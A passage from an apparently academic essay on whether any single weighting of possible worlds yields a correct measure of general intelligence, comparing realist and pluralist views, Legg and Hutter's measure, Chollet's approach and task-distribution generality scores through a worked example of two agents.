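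Dominitz and Manski think intelligence consists largely in drawing up a realistic list of possible worlds, one that doesn't rule out possibilities without good reason or ignore credible information by leaving everything open. They admit that "realistic" is as vague as "intelligence". On their view, an evaluator who decides which worlds to include is already using the ability that the measure is supposed to capture.

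**Ontological assumptions.** If our universe is not computable, Legg and Hutter's measure excludes it, though the measure may include close approximations of it. Excluding a world can change the result. If world 1 were not computable, G would beat S on every weighting, because G does better in both of the other worlds. What exists also affects what the weights can mean. If only one world exists, the weights can express beliefs or values. Someone who thinks that all computable worlds exist could also treat the weights as shares of reality, but would then have to explain why one reference machine gives the correct shares.

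Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition assumes a separate agent, a world whose nature doesn't depend on the observer, and goals that exist from the start. Real agents are part of the world, and their goals may form as they deal with one another. Their claim that the standard picture excludes worlds containing other intelligent agents goes too far, since a program can simulate someone whose goals develop in response to what the agent does. Their objection is stronger for the agent being measured, because someone must draw that agent's boundary and fix its rewards before the measure can be applied. Weinbaum and Veitas would study how agents and goals form. But they accept that nobody can speak clearly about this process, so their approach doesn't yet provide a rival measure by Carnap's standard of exactness.

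**Evaluative assumptions.** A weight can also express how much success in a world matters, so an evaluator can give world 1 the most weight without believing it is likely. Weinbaum and Veitas explain that a single "universal goal" couldn't remove this choice, because whatever an agent did to achieve some of the goals within it would work against others.

We can't tell from a weighting which assumptions produced it. One evaluator may give world 1 a probability of 1/2 and an importance of 1/2, while another gives it a probability of 1/4 and an importance of 1. Both weights are 1/4, so the evaluators will agree on the score until new evidence changes one of the probabilities.

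### One capacity or many

Realists about intelligence reject the premise that nothing singles out one weighting. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, by Ninell Oldenburg, Ruchira Dhar and Anders Søgaard, divides realism into three claims: that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that one can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Genewein and colleagues come close to this view when they place AI systems on a continuum that ends with AIXI. They argue that a continuum makes it unnecessary to define exact thresholds for human-level or superhuman AI. But AIXI depends on a reference machine, so each reference machine has its own continuum and endpoint.

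A realist can reply that nobody has found the right machine yet. Early thermometers also disagreed with one another, yet temperature turned out to be a single quantity, so present disagreement doesn't show that there is nothing to discover. But scientists settled on a scale of temperature because it appears in many laws. A realist would need something similar for intelligence, such as a weighting whose scores predict how quickly agents master new kinds of work when other scores don't. Universal weightings have no such record, partly because nobody can compute them.

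Pluralists deny all three realist claims. Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate this view with desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can say that ants and forest animals have different ways of solving the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that route planning is only an observer's description of what the ant does.

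The ants show that no strategy is best everywhere, but realists can accept that, since AIXI doesn't get full reward in every world either. The lack of a common scale is therefore a better argument for pluralism. Even if both animals plan routes, it is unclear how much success in the forest should make up for failure in the desert.

Pluralism also has a drawback. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent, and we can no longer use the word to distinguish between them. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, may then be more useful to study. They also treat realism and pluralism as the ends of a spectrum. Someone in the middle might say only that S is more intelligent at the task in world 1 and G at the other two.

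Pluralism about intelligence is different from the claim that there are many valid measures of general intelligence. A realist can accept several imperfect measures of one capacity, while a strict pluralist thinks there are no valid general measures, only separate measures for separate abilities.

### Several definitions, or a different word

François Chollet accepts that many definitions of intelligence may be valid in different contexts and offers his own as a useful one. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so one could calculate a general fitness score. But even the fittest person is helpless at the bottom of the ocean or on Venus, so the score is general only across tasks human bodies can do.

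Chollet thinks human intelligence is limited in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can solve puzzles in two dimensions but are nearly helpless in four. Chollet would therefore choose a range of human tasks first and measure AI systems within it. This gives a definite answer for each range, but whether one range is more valuable than another remains subjective. Bennett calls both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's "highly subjective" because both depend on an interpreter.

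*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that if intelligence is a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how people classify things, then its formula measures it. This goes too far, because a different formula could be the one that measures it. The paper also argues that if intelligence isn't a natural kind, the formula still measures a real physical quantity that helps to explain things. That is a good defence of the formula as a useful measure.

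Dhar and colleagues, who would measure generality instead of intelligence, define a model's generality as

E(M) = the average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks. Dhar and colleagues argue that one can aim for broad competence without believing in a hidden trait behind it or in a fixed list of important tasks. They are right, and this avoids part of the dispute between realists and pluralists. But Q is another weighting, and the choice of Q can change whether S or G is more general. If Q follows the first weights for S and G, S has a generality of 0.59 and G has 0.54. With the second weights, S has 0.39 and G has 0.57. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, but someone has to decide what the sample should represent.

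### Narrowing the family

*The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, proves that whether an agent counts as general can depend on the distribution of tasks. The proof puts all the weight either on a task the agent does well or on one it does badly. Anyone who claims that an agent is general must therefore name a distribution or a limited class of distributions.

Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make an agent lose its generality. The proof doesn't support this. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 90% of tasks to count as general, and it succeeds on 95%. An evaluator would have to move more than 5% of the weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails to bring it below the threshold. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the threshold. Similarly, with the first weights, an evaluator would have to move 1/21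 of the total weight, or about 4.8%, from world 1 to world 3 to make S and G tie.

Limiting the class of weightings is a compromise between defending one measure and accepting them all. Some statements hold for every weighting of a finite list of worlds. For example, G's average in the three worlds is never below 0.5, its worst result, while S's can fall to 0.1. Other statements hold only for a narrower class of weightings. For example, S has the higher average whenever each world counts at least twice as much as the next.

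Axioms can define such a class. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that stronger axioms give more informative scales. An evaluator who assumes only that comparisons are consistent can rank systems, but the distances between them have no meaning. The paper leaves open how to compare two systems when one beats the other on some tasks but not on others, as with S and G. An axiom that ranked S and G would have to state how much success in one world makes up for failure in another.

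*Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (2025) gives axioms for scoring agents on groups of tasks. The score must treat the groups symmetrically and discourage uneven results. Better results must not lower the score unless they make performance across the groups more uneven. These axioms allow a restricted family of formulas, and evaluators still have to supply the success thresholds and costs. McCane's five conditions on intervention complexity similarly lead to a different reward for each resource.

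Designers can also restrict the worlds themselves. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds a computable family of worlds from combinations of rules. The difficulty depends on how many rules the designers leave out of training, and on which ones. Generalising therefore has an exact meaning in these worlds, and evaluators can measure it. But this measure is narrow, since doing well in these worlds is only a small step towards coping with unfamiliar situations in general.

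### Whether anything goes

Inflation also has several legitimate measures. Suppose rents rise by 10% and medicine prices fall by 5%. A student who spends 80% of their money on rent and 20% on medicine sees prices rise by 7%. A pensioner with the opposite spending pattern sees them fall by 2%. Both figures are correct, but an index based only on the price of diamonds would be wrong for both people.

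Once someone has stated the weights, intelligence scores can be right or wrong in the same way. If the three worlds count equally, G averages 0.57 and S averages 0.40, and nobody who accepts those weights can reasonably deny that G did better. An evaluator can also reject weightings that are too far from what "intelligence" means, such as those that make doing nothing almost the most intelligent policy. If an agent improves in every world on an agreed list, its average rises however those worlds are weighted.

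The comparison with inflation fails when the evaluator has no purpose in mind. Once statisticians have decided whose costs to measure, such as students' or pensioners', they can get most of the weights from what those people buy. An evaluator who knows where an agent will work, or what its users need, can choose weights in a similar way. Someone who wants to measure intelligence for no particular user, place or purpose has no such data. That person will find it hard to reject the premise that no fact singles out one weighting, unless realists discover a law that does.
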